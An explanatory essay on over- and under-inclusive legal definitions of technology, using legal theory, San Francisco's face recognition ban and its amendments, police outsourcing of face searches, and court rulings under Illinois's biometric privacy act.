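# How Laws That Restrict AI Define Their Targets Too Broadly or Too Narrowly

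## What makes a legal definition of a technology too broad or too narrow?

A law that restricts a technology has to define it. The definition determines who needs a licence, who risks a fine and who is unaffected. Legislators and agencies have written such definitions for computers, encryption software, hacking tools, face scanners and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Many of these definitions have covered products they were not meant to restrict, or left out the products that prompted the law.

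In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett calls a legal definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that don't need regulating given the regulation's objective, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that should be covered. Avoiding these faults makes up two of Schuett's six requirements for legal definitions. Both faults depend on the law's purpose, so nobody can identify them by reading the definition alone.

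A single definition can be both too broad and too narrow. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) imagines a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. Police arrest two men under it. One is a passenger who nodded off upright while waiting for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. The statute is plainly meant to stop people from using the station as lodgings, yet on the ordinary meaning of "sleep", only the passenger has broken it.

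Careless drafting only partly explains why legal definitions are too broad or too narrow. The legal theorist Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, argues that rules are generalisations, and that most generalisations fit the reasons behind them imperfectly. For example, a legislature that sets the driving age at sixteen wants responsible drivers, but age tracks responsibility only roughly, so the rule excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and allows some reckless forty-year-olds to drive. Age is a proxy, a feature that is easy to check and stands in for the quality legislators want. A police officer can check a date of birth on a licence but has no such way to check responsibility. For Schauer, the age limit is a rule because officials apply it even where it gives the wrong answer. If they dropped it in every such case, it would be a rule of thumb.

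### Counting the errors

Suppose that 1,000 software tools are on the market and 40 of them cause the harm a new law is meant to prevent. The law's definition covers 200 tools, 30 of them harmful, so it wrongly covers 170 harmless tools and misses 10 harmful ones. It covers three-quarters of the harmful tools, but 85 per cent of the tools it covers are harmless. Because harmful tools are rare in this example, even a definition that excludes four-fifths of the harmless tools will cover mostly harmless ones.

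Now suppose the definition uses a threshold, so that the rule applies, for example, to any tool that can process more than a set number of records in an hour. Lawmakers can change the number or replace it with a different feature. The figures below, like those above, are invented.

| Definition | Tools it covers | Harmful tools among them | Harmless tools it covers (overreach) | Harmful tools it misses (underreach) |
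|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 200 | 30 | 170 | 10 |
| Lower threshold | 400 | 38 | 362 | 2 |
| Higher threshold | 80 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Better proxy | 60 | 36 | 24 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold restricts 8 more harmful tools and 192 more harmless ones, or 24 harmless tools for each harmful one. Raising it exempts 110 harmless tools and 10 harmful ones, or 11 harmless tools for each harmful one. The lower threshold is the best of the three if missing one harmful tool does more damage than restricting 24 harmless ones, and the higher threshold is best if missing one does less damage than restricting 11. As long as the law relies on records per hour, moving the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

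Changing the proxy can reduce both kinds of error. A definition based on what a tool does with the records, instead of how many it handles, might cover 60 tools, 36 of them harmful. It would miss fewer harmful tools and restrict fewer harmless ones than either the original or the higher threshold, so it is better than both no matter how serious a miss is. The lower threshold still misses fewer harmful tools, two against four, but it is better overall only if one miss is worse than 169 needless restrictions. However, better proxies usually take more work to check.

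All these counts rest on the figure of 40, and people will dispute it. If the tools are for surveillance, someone who thinks the law exists to prevent wrongful arrests may count 40 harmful tools. Someone who thinks that tracking people is itself an injury counts 60 more, 50 of which the definition already covers. On that second view, the definition, with the same wording, wrongly covers 120 tools instead of 170 and misses 20 instead of 10. Many complaints that a law is too broad are disagreements about what the law is for, and better drafting cannot resolve them.

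### Vehicles in the park

The best-known example in this field is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The legal philosopher Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, used it to show that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes count. Hart thought that logic could not settle the doubtful cases and that a sound decision about them draws on some idea of what the law ought to be.

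The aeroplane example probably came from a real case. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) traces it to *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal law against moving stolen vehicles across state lines did not apply to an aeroplane.

Fuller replied that even the core depends on purpose. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it may not be what the rule is meant to keep out. Fuller argued that we know a noisy car must stay out only because the answer is the same whether the rule exists to keep the park quiet or to keep strollers safe. For other objects, the answer depends on which purpose the rule serves. A fast bicycle is dangerous but makes no noise. A portable loudspeaker is a nuisance, but the word "vehicle" doesn't cover it, and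 that omission is an error only if the aim was quiet.

Vagueness and overbreadth are separate problems, and fixing the first can make the second worse. In *The “No Vehicles in the Park” riddle solved by the U.S. Code*, Blackman (2010) points out that US federal law has a general definition of "vehicle" that covers any contrivance capable of carrying people or goods on land, including baby carriages, skateboards and wheelchairs. If a park used this definition to ban vehicles, it would have far fewer borderline cases, but the ban would also cover wheelchairs.

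Judges can sometimes correct such results. In 1868 the Supreme Court held that a statute against obstructing the mail did not apply to an officer who had arrested a mail carrier. But judges need the authority to depart from a statute's words, and Schauer argues that a legal system may reasonably withhold it. Such a system accepts some bad outcomes to prevent judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting the rule according to what they think best.

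Courts may find it easier to fix a law that is too broad than one that is too narrow. In the 1991 article, Schauer gives the example of a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog seems a modest change, while extending the rule to bears and pigs looks more like making a new one, though Schauer warns that this impression depends on a view about which misuse of official power is worse. The difference is greater in criminal law, where courts read prohibitions strictly, so a statute that is too narrow will often stay that way until the legislature amends it.

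### Rules, standards and what they cost

If definitions so often cover too much or too little, a legislature might enact the law's purpose instead. The legal scholar Diver considered that option in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, using a 1959 American rule that barred anyone from flying commercial airliners after their sixtieth birthday. A rule that enacted the purpose would bar any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". Another alternative would list in tables every disqualifying combination of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors.

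The age limit is easy to understand, but it grounds safe pilots of 61 and may leave unsafe ones of 58 in the cockpit. The "unreasonable risk" version seems to fit the rule's purpose, but two examiners can disagree about the same pilot. The tables might sort pilots accurately, but they would be laborious to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit raises the same problems. An exemption for the "reasonably healthy" is vague, while one for pilots who can run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but a poor test of whether someone can fly safely.

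*An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) treated the precision of legal rules as an economic choice. Diver drew loosely on its scheme to list four factors in that choice: how far people comply, how often the rule gives the wrong result, and how much work it takes to write and to apply. A precise rule is easier to apply but harder to write, since its drafters need information about its effects and have to agree on where the line goes. Large legislatures therefore tend towards open-ended wording, which requires less agreement. A vague law can still reach too far or not far enough, because officials who misread it make the same two errors as drafters who put a clear line in the wrong place.

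In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards such as "unreasonable risk", whose content a court or agency decides afterwards, when it judges what people did. Rules cost more to create, but standards cost more each time someone has to work out what is allowed or a court has to rule. Rules are therefore worth the extra cost when many people face the same question repeatedly, as exporters and software companies do. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can find out cheaply what it means.

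Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. The age limit for pilots is crude mainly because it is simple, not because it is a rule. The medical tables are also a rule, but a more detailed one. A legislature unhappy with a crude definition can therefore add detail instead of making the definition vague, provided somebody is willing to take on the extra work that a more complex law requires.

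### The parts of a prohibition

How far a prohibition extends depends at least as much on its operative verb, which states what people may not do with the defined thing, as on the definition itself. The memorial truck is legal if the park's rule forbids *driving* a vehicle there and illegal if it forbids *keeping* one there, though the truck counts as a vehicle in both cases. A ban on possessing a technology extends to devices whose owners never use the restricted function, as San Francisco discovered when its face recognition ban outlawed the city's own iPhones.

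Exceptions then exclude some things, such as ambulances or the gardeners' lorry. The law also has to specify whom it binds. A rule that binds only city departments leaves a private company free to do the same thing with the same equipment. Schuett calls whom a regulation binds its personal scope, and distinguishes this from its material scope (what it regulates), territorial scope (where it applies) and temporal scope (when it applies).

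The penalty affects how much harm each mistake does, though it doesn't change what the law covers on paper. A five-dollar fine does little harm to a wrongly convicted passenger. Diver observes that worries about over- and under-inclusion dominate where misclassifying a case does serious harm, and cites the Supreme Court's objections to rigid death penalty statutes. A severe penalty probably also widens a vague law in practice, because people who might go to prison will avoid conduct that the law only arguably covers.

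### The proxies in AI laws

Schuett advises lawmakers to define regulated AI systems by the technical approach, application or capability that causes the particular risk, rather than by the term "artificial intelligence." AI laws also define their targets by company size and by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each of these proxies can make a definition too broad or too narrow.

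| Proxy | Example | Harmless thing it may cover | Harmful thing it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | A program that plays board games | A biased scoring formula that uses older statistics |
| Training compute | Models above a set number of operations | A very large model with no dangerous skills | A smaller model that has them |
| Capability | Able to act physically on its surroundings | A robot vacuum cleaner | A system with an ability nobody tested for |
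| Use | Face recognition | Unlocking one's own phone | The same software in a use that the law does not list |
| Company size | Annual revenue | A minor product of a giant firm | A dangerous product of a small one |

Laws count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of the kind of number that computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. The count is the total for the whole training run, not the number performed per second.

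A law that covers only modern machine learning can be too narrow because it excludes algorithms that use older statistical methods. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, gives an example from 2020, when British regulators used an algorithm based on decades-old statistical methods to grade pupils whose exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic. Pupils and parents protested, and senior officials resigned.

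### Why a fixed definition drifts

A definition that fits a technology well when a law passes can fit it badly five years later. Hart noticed that people keep inventing new variants of familiar things. Even a precise word can become vague when something unforeseen turns up, a property that philosophers call open texture. Schauer illustrates it with J.L. Austin's example of a goldfinch that meets every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. In the case of AI, an influential definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". O'Shaughnessy points out that programs that generate pictures and text arguably do none of these. A later EU draft added the word "content".

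A numerical threshold can also become too broad or too narrow over time, and sometimes both at once. As ordinary products improve, a threshold that only rare machines used to reach begins to cover common ones. Meanwhile, engineers learn to get the same dangerous result with machines that fall below the threshold.

Manufacturers can also respond to a definition by changing a product so that it falls just outside the wording but keeps most of the restricted function, whereas a pilot cannot change a date of birth. Such a product is called a design-around. Because manufacturers can change their products, a proxy that correctly sorted most of the 1,000 tools in the earlier example before the law passed might sort them badly a year later.

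Lawmakers can amend a definition, but Diver notes that amendment is costly and that the losses continue in the meantime. In *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, Fon and Parisi formally model how specific laws should be, based partly on how quickly law goes out of date and how much litigation there is. O'Shaughnessy suggests that the legislature enact a broad definition and that an agency write the precise ones and revise them as the technology changes. This works only if the agency can revise its definitions easily, because a list or number that is hard to revise will become outdated just as one in a statute does.

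## Why did San Francisco's face recognition ban outlaw city iPhones but miss police workarounds?

In 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition. The city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, enacted the ban through Ordinance 107-19, *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019). The ordinance passed its first vote ten to one in May and took effect on 15 July. The supervisors wrote in its findings that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of "continuous government monitoring".

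Within months, city staff found that the ordinance had outlawed their work iPhones. Some police officers continued to get face searches by asking other police forces to run them.

### Why a switched-off phone was illegal

The ordinance defined face recognition technology as an automated or partly automated process that "assists in identifying or verifying" a person by their face. Section 19B.2(d) made it unlawful for any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it.

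Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone when its owner looks at it, fits that definition because it automatically verifies from the face that the person is the owner. The definition did not require the process to serve surveillance or to search a database of strangers. A department that buys such a phone has obtained the technology and retains it for as long as it keeps the phone, even if it stops using Face ID by switching it off.

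The ordinance seems to have covered face recognition software even when it was turned off. It banned "use" separately, so "obtain" and "retain" would add very little unless they covered software that wasn't running. One could object that the definition describes a process, and that a feature nobody has turned on isn't a process. But Lee Hepner, an aide to Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who led the ban, told Wired that the city's Face ID phones were illegal even with the feature off, according to Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban*.

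The drafters had thought about phones, but they put the exemption in the wrong place. Most of the ordinance requires departments to get the Board's approval of a written policy before they buy or use "surveillance technology", such as cameras and licence plate readers. The definition excludes office telephones and "personal communication devices", which include ordinary mobile phones. But the ban uses a separate term, "face recognition technology". The exemption therefore freed departments from writing a surveillance policy for each phone but did not exempt the face recognition inside it. The ban also began "Notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter 19B", so it would have overridden a conflicting exemption elsewhere in the chapter.

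The ordinance counted any city official as a "department", so, read literally, it arguably made it illegal for an official to unlock even a privately owned iPhone with face recognition.

The ban on possession did cover one system that the supervisors would have wanted to ban. Around the time that staff were taking inventory of the city's technology, the police asked a supplier, DataWorks Plus, to disable a face recognition system for searching mug shots, a company vice-president told Wired. Neither the public nor Peskin's office had known about the system. A ban on use alone would have let the police keep it unused until the politics changed.

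Deleting "verifying" from the definition might have kept city iPhones legal. Verification compares a face with one stored record, while identification searches for a match among many, a distinction that the EU's AI Act later adopted. But a detective who compares a suspect's photo with a single mug shot is also verifying, so the shorter definition would have allowed some police use of face recognition.

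### What the December amendment changed

The Board fixed the phone problem in December 2019 with Ordinance 286-19, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), which passed unanimously. It left the definition as it was and changed the prohibition. A department may now possess face recognition technology on city-issued software or devices if it meets four conditions:

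- The technology is a stock feature that the manufacturer installed, and the city needs the product's other functions for essential work.
- The department did not acquire the product for its face recognition.
- Nobody can delete the feature.
- The department does not use it.

Before a department buys a new product with face recognition, it must find in writing that it isn't buying the product for that purpose. The city's purchaser must also find in writing that face recognition is a stock feature, that the product's other functions are necessary for essential work, and that the product is unavailable without the feature. If the product counts as surveillance technology, the Board must approve a policy as well. The old exemption for phones does help here, because it spares them this last step. Departments that possess face recognition must also certify every year that they are complying.

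City workers could therefore keep their iPhones but had to unlock them with passcodes, according to Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019). The amendment fixed the overly broad ban on "retain" but not the one on "use", so it remains illegal for workers to unlock their own work phones by face, even though this has nothing to do with government monitoring. Brookline, Massachusetts, more simply exempted personal devices from its ban.

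Ordinance 286-19 also made it harder to sue. Under the first version, any violation counted as an injury, and a resident could sue after giving the city notice and 30 days to respond. Since the amendment, a resident can sue only if the department fails to correct the violation within those 30 days. That makes sense for a missing document, which a department can supply late, but it is much less clear how a department would correct a face search that another police force has already run.

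### Did the new wording permit outside searches?

The amendment added a phrase to the ban itself, and the phrase may have done more than the supervisors intended.

| Section 19B.2(d) | Ordinance 107-19 | Ordinance 286-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned technology | Any face recognition technology | Any such technology "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device" |
| Banned information | Any information obtained from the technology | The same, with the "City-issued" phrase added at the end |
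| Results received by accident | Allowed if the department did not ask for them and logs them | Unchanged, but moved to subsection (e) |

Suppose a San Francisco officer emails a suspect's photo to the police in neighbouring Daly City, who run it through their own face recognition software and send back a name. The officer has broken the law under the first text, which covers information obtained from face recognition no matter whose software produced it. Under the second text, the ban on the technology no longer seems to apply, because San Francisco did not issue the software.

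The scope of the ban on information now depends on what the phrase "City-issued" describes. If it describes the technology, the ban covers only results from San Francisco's own systems, and the Daly City search is legal. If it describes where the officer obtains or uses the information, an officer who opens the reply on a city computer breaks the law, but one who hears the name over a private phone might not.

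The rest of the section supports reading the ban more broadly. Subsection (e) excuses accidental receipt of face recognition results only if the department did not "request or solicit" them, a condition that makes most sense if the results come from someone else. Subsection (k) allows departments to receive information that outsiders gather with surveillance technology, except where the ban restricts it, which implies that the ban restricts some of it. The amendment's purposes, as listed in the ordinance's official title, do not include legalising outside searches. The new phrase can also be explained without that purpose, because it lets officials use Face ID on their own phones.

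The broader reading still seems better, although both subsections date from the first version and the Board may have forgotten to update them when it narrowed the ban. The police themselves adopted the broader reading. In a January 2021 bulletin, they warned all officers that using face recognition information from "city or non-city entities" was unlawful outside very narrow exceptions, as the San Francisco Police Department (2023) later told the Board.

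### The searches that police asked others to run

That letter to the Board also listed four requests by two officers for outside face searches, all made after the amended text took effect in January 2020. In May 2020 one officer sent photos from two robberies and an assault to a fusion centre, an office where state and local forces share intelligence. In June 2021 another officer sent footage of a stabbing suspect to a fusion centre and, six days later, to the Daly City police. None of the searches produced a match. A San Francisco officer eventually recognised the stabbing suspect from an ordinary alert.

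The department held its first training on the ordinance in September 2020, fourteen months after the law took effect, so ignorance of it might explain the first officer's requests. Ignorance is a poor excuse for the second officer's requests, which came five months after the bulletin.

The Washington Post counted at least five San Francisco searches, probably because one of the four requests concerned two separate crimes. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that police admitted to six. Accounts also differ on whether the officers were investigated. The department's log records an internal affairs investigation of the first officer and an investigation of the second by the city's Department of Police Accountability, but according to Techdirt's *To The Surprise Of Absolutely No One, Cops Under Facial Recognition Bans*, a police spokesperson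 said there were no investigations and no discipline.

Austin, Texas, banned police face recognition in 2020, but its officers have since received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring force, and some appear to have been matches. That force, in the town of Leander, used the face search company Clearview AI, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*. The Markup had reported the problem well before the Post's investigation, in *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021), which examined 17 such laws.

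San Francisco police also got face recognition results without asking for a face search. Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches* (2020) reports that in 2020 they circulated a bulletin with a suspect's picture and asked neighbouring agencies for help finding the person. Staff at the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, the Bay Area's fusion centre, ran the picture through face recognition and sent back the results. The exception for accidental receipt might cover this, provided the police did not solicit the search and logged the result. This search is not among the four requests in the 2023 log.

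Two San Francisco police officers worked at the centre, and the city's police chief chaired its executive board, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF asked for documents about the arrangement and received only one email until it filed a formal complaint. The city's public records body later ruled unanimously that the police had broken state and local records laws.

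All these counts are minimums. The Post found that investigators rarely mention face recognition in their reports. They treat a match as a lead instead of as evidence, so prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it. An inventory can turn up a phone or a mug-shot server, but not an emailed request to a colleague in the next town.

### The Secure Justice lawsuit

Enforcement has fallen largely to Secure Justice, a non-profit whose director, Brian Hofer, helped draft the ordinance. It sued the city in July 2024. The complaint, quoted in 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025), alleges that the police violated the ban by outsourcing searches to Daly City and the regional intelligence centre. The suit also alleges that the police left several instances out of their annual reports. KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating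 facial recognition bans* (2024) reported that Secure Justice wants a court order against the practice and an audit of the past five years.

Much of the case concerns the use policies that the ordinance requires for existing equipment. Secure Justice says the police failed to produce 42 of them. It sent a formal notice about missing policies in June 2023, which started a 30-day period for fixing the problem. A month later, the San Francisco Police Department replied in *Allegation of 19B Violation* (2023) that the original deadline had been impossible to meet. The city's technology committee, with three staff, would have had to process more than 180 impact reports and as many policies from 32 departments in about six months.

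That excuse was somewhat convincing in 2020, but it is less so now. The San Francisco Controller's Office audit *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (October 2025) found that 31 technologies in use since before the ordinance still had no approved policy, including 22 that belonged to the police.

The suit was still pending in July 2026, when Hofer told 48 Hills that Secure Justice was "presently litigating" over the ban (*What happened to SF's privacy culture?*). A ruling could settle whether the phrase "City-issued" permits outside searches, unless the court decides the case on other grounds.

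Future suits may be harder to bring. In September 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey proposed removing the financial consequences for departments that lose, arguing that the ordinance encourages "baseless but costly lawsuits". EFF replied that officials seldom want to expose their peers, and that residents can't enforce the ordinance themselves unless they can recover their legal fees when they win. The bill was still pending in 2026, according to San Francisco Public Press' *Provision in megabill could lead to more surveillance in SF*.

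### Following people without using their faces

Even a perfectly enforced ban would miss Track, a video analysis tool from the American company Veritone. Track follows people through footage by their build, hair, clothing and accessories. An investigator picks out a person, and the software looks for similar figures in recordings from other cameras to help police trace where the person went. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that about 400 customers used Track, including police departments and universities. Veritone's chief executive told the magazine that Track was meant to help investigators where the law kept them from tracking faces.

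That makes Track a design-around. San Francisco's definition covers only identification or verification based on the face, so a tool that ignores the face falls outside it, however well it works. Track is limited because people change their clothes and matching a red jacket doesn't reveal the wearer's name. But the supervisors feared continuous monitoring as well as misidentification, and following one person from camera to camera is a form of continuous monitoring.

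Track would still need approval in San Francisco because the city's definition of surveillance technology covers any software that processes visual information capable of being associated with an individual. The San Francisco Police Department does not list Track in its published inventory.

### What changed in 2024

The police can now postpone that approval more easily. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy to the Board. Under the current San Francisco Administrative Code, they may then keep using the technology unless the Board votes to disapprove the policy. If the police bought Track, they could start using it before the Board reviewed a policy for it.

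Proposition E also removed police drones and public safety cameras from the surveillance chapter, as long as other chapters of the city code expressly exempt them. The Controller's auditors read this as allowing police to use drones with face recognition in vehicle pursuits. The ban begins with "Notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter 19B", which would have overridden any phone exemption elsewhere in the chapter. But the auditors are probably right, because those words override only Chapter 19B, and the drone exemption also rests on another chapter.

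From the start, the ordinance has exempted the District Attorney and the Sheriff in their investigative work if they certify that compliance would obstruct it. The auditors counted 26 exempt technologies at the District Attorney's office and 22 at the Sheriff's, including face recognition software at both. The ordinance never covered private businesses, but other laws, such as the Illinois biometric privacy statute, put duties on companies.

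In December 2024, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors passed Ordinance 284-24, *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024), which left the ban unchanged but reduced the reporting requirements. Departments now report every two years instead of annually, and they no longer have to describe what surveillance data they shared with outside bodies. However, they must summarise any complaints about receiving information from face recognition, which should help expose outsourced searches if people learn enough about them to complain.

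### The case for and against a blanket ban

Supporters of the ban thought no set of permitted uses would make the technology safe in government hands. The ACLU of Northern California, in *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban*, called face surveillance incompatible with a healthy democracy. In Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues SFPD for Violating Facial Recognition Ban*, Hofer points to wrongful arrests elsewhere in the country and says all but one of the known victims were Black.

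Some of the evidence for the ban is weaker than it looks. The lawsuit cites a 35 per cent error rate for darker-skinned women, which appears to come from Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018). That study tested software that classifies faces as male or female. Police searches match faces to names, so the figure is weak evidence of how often those searches go wrong.

A better argument for a blanket ban is that narrower rules are harder to check. If a law allowed searches only for violent crimes, for example, someone would have to verify the reason for each search, and police departments already disclose little about their searches. A blanket ban at least makes every search that police request a violation, if its wording covers such requests.

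Stop Crime SF's *Statement on San Francisco's Ban of Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) opposed the ban. The residents' group agreed that the technology had problems and that nobody should use it yet, but it wanted a moratorium instead because it expected accuracy to improve. It thought face recognition would help find missing children and people with dementia, and help fight sex trafficking. It also wanted an exemption for large public events. A moratorium with the same definition and verbs would also have outlawed the iPhones, so the group's objection is to the ban's length and lack of exceptions.

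The outsourced searches give a little evidence about how many crimes go unsolved because of the ban. San Francisco's logged searches found nobody, and police solved the stabbing through an officer's memory. Austin's searches apparently produced some matches, but that alone doesn't establish that the matches led police to the right people or that ordinary detective work would have failed.

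## What did Illinois's biometric privacy law cover, and what did its amendment change?

Unlike San Francisco's ban, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) applies to companies and other private entities but not to state or local agencies. It also regulates the technology rather than forbidding it. A company may collect a fingerprint or face scan if it first explains in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and gets written consent. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data.

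Anyone aggrieved by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or for actual damages if those are higher. In August 2024 the legislature reduced what plaintiffs can recover but didn't change the definition of a biometric identifier, and arguments over what the Act covers have continued.

The bill's co-sponsor in the state House called it urgent because Pay By Touch, which ran the largest fingerprint scan system in Illinois, had gone bankrupt, leaving thousands of customers wondering what would happen to their data. Unlike a password, a stolen fingerprint can't be replaced. The Illinois General Assembly also wrote in its findings that the full consequences of biometric technology were not yet known, which suggests that legislators were thinking beyond fingerprint readers in shops.

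### Two definitions and a list of exclusions

The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* defines a "biometric identifier" as a retina or iris scan, a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a "scan of hand or face geometry". It defines "biometric information" as information "based on an individual's biometric identifier used to identify an individual". Without the second definition, a company could arguably escape the Act by converting each fingerprint into a number and storing only the number.

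The law covers only the identifiers it lists, so it seems not to cover software that recognises people by their walk, or a tool like Veritone's Track, which follows people by build and clothing.

The definition then excludes many items, including photographs, signatures, tattoo descriptions, and physical descriptions such as height and hair colour. Information derived from an excluded item does not count as biometric information. The definition also excludes information "captured from a patient in a health care setting" and information collected, used or stored for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

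A separate section of BIPA exempts financial institutions subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law with its own privacy rules. Federal judges have dismissed BIPA suits against universities over software that monitors students during online exams, because a university that handles student loans can count as a financial institution. The exemption depends on what kind of institution holds the data, so it covers even face scans unrelated to lending.

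### Face templates made from photographs

The first large dispute was about photo services. In the Northern District of Illinois, *Rivera v. Google, Inc.* (2017) concerned the face "templates" that Google allegedly computed to group pictures of the same person in Google Photos. Lindabeth Rivera had no Google Photos account, but someone else had taken about eleven photographs of her on an Android phone, which uploaded them automatically.

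Google argued that because the Act excludes photographs and information derived from them, it also excludes templates computed from photographs and covers only scans of people who are physically present. Judge Edmond Chang rejected this because the "derived from" exclusion is part of the definition of biometric *information*. A template, as the plaintiffs described it, is a scan of face geometry and therefore a biometric *identifier*. That definition doesn't depend on how a company takes the measurements, just as a fingerprint is still a fingerprint whether it is taken with ink or digitally. Under this reading, Google could store photographs freely but needed consent to measure the faces in them.

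Google also warned that on this reading the Act would apply to anyone running photo-organising software at home. The judge doubted this, but added that even if it were true, it might be a good reason to amend the Act, not to depart from its plain meaning.

Shutterfly, a photo-sharing company, made much the same argument in *Monroy v. Shutterfly, Inc.* (Justia). The plaintiff, Alejandro Monroy, said a Shutterfly user in Chicago had uploaded his picture and tagged it with his name. The court acknowledged that the argument about photographs had obvious appeal, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Face Scanning Lawsuit Against Shutterfly Survives Motion to Dismiss*. But Judge Joan Gottschall pointed out that fingerprints and retinal scans can apparently be taken from images too, Courthouse News reported. If a face scan didn't count because it came from an image, those presumably wouldn't count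 either.

Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges must assume the plaintiffs' account is true. Google won Rivera's case in December 2018, but its win left the reading of the definition in place. Perkins Coie's *Google Defeats Biometric Privacy Lawsuit on Article III Standing Grounds* explains that the same judge found no injury of the kind that federal courts require. Eight months later the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in California, took the opposite view of a similar injury in *Patel v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019). It held that making a face template without consent invades a person's private affairs, and it let a class of Facebook users proceed. Facebook settled for $650 million.

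Whether these rulings stretched the Act too far depends on its purpose. The Act's findings give more support to the reading that the legislature was worried about companies holding measurements that people can't change. A large collection of face templates raises that concern directly, though a template that never leaves someone's own computer poses much less of that risk. If the legislature was instead worried about shops and payment companies, sorting holiday pictures has little to do with its concern.

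### Face data that cannot identify anyone

Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature found each face in a picture, straightened and scaled it, and turned it into a string of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition, then deleted the signature a fraction of a second after creating it.

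The trial judge thought it absurd to require consent from every stranger who appeared in a photograph. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024) because the Act protects "a person's or a customer's" data, which includes strangers' data. Meta, Facebook's owner, still won because the court held that something on the statutory list is a biometric identifier only if it can identify someone, and that face signatures could not identify people who had no template. Facebook had in fact matched Zellmer, the plaintiff, to a woman. He showed that a signature could predict age and gender, but neither identifies an individual.

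The definition doesn't state this requirement. The court took it from the ordinary meaning of "identifier" and relied on *Bond v. United States*. In that case, a woman had spread irritant chemicals on the door knob and mailbox of her husband's mistress. The federal definition of a chemical weapon literally covered the chemicals, but the Supreme Court refused to apply a law about chemical warfare to a domestic assault.

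This removed some overreach without an amendment, and the court noted that Meta would otherwise have to abandon services or risk perpetual liability. But a face signature is meant to identify the person in a picture, and it can do so when that person has a template on file. This leaves an awkward boundary, because the Act may cover the signatures of Zellmer's friends but not his own. The court did not decide whether making a signature and almost instantly deleting it counts as "collecting" it.

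The decision doesn't bind Illinois courts, as Williams points out in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Could Lower BIPA Risk but Threat Remains*. Its test is also whether data *could* identify someone, so a company can't avoid the law merely by promising not to identify anyone. An Illinois federal court had already rejected that defence from Apple in 2020. In June 2026 a California judge let voiceprint claims against Meta go ahead because the parties still disputed whether its recordings could identify the speaker, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

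### Nurses' fingerprints and virtual sunglasses

In *Mosby v. Ingalls Memorial Hospital* (2023), nurses who had to scan their fingerprints to open medicine cabinets sued, arguing that the health care exclusion applied only to patients' information. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed. It read the "or" in the exclusion as separating two categories, and the second, which covers information for treatment, payment and operations, does not mention patients. Fingerprints that nurses scan to get patients' medicine fall into that second category. But the court said it was not exempting everything collected from health workers, so a hospital that uses their fingerprints for another purpose may still need consent.

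Retailers then invoked the exclusion for eyewear. Many of them offer "virtual try-on" tools, which scan a shopper's face through a phone or laptop camera and show how a product would look. In *Applying BIPA's Health Care Exemption to Virtual Try-On Technologies*, Crespo and Mitruka discuss a suit over Christian Dior's sunglasses that a court dismissed under the exclusion.

Gunnar Optiks, which sells glasses meant to relieve eye strain from screens, has had less success. It first relied on the "patient" half of the exclusion in state court. The Appellate Court of Illinois (2024) recounted that the trial judge had dismissed the claims about prescription glasses but not those about non-prescription ones. It ruled that someone trying on non-prescription sunglasses online is not a "patient" in a "health care setting", according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Privacy Law Doesn't Include Nonprescription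 Eyewear* (2024).

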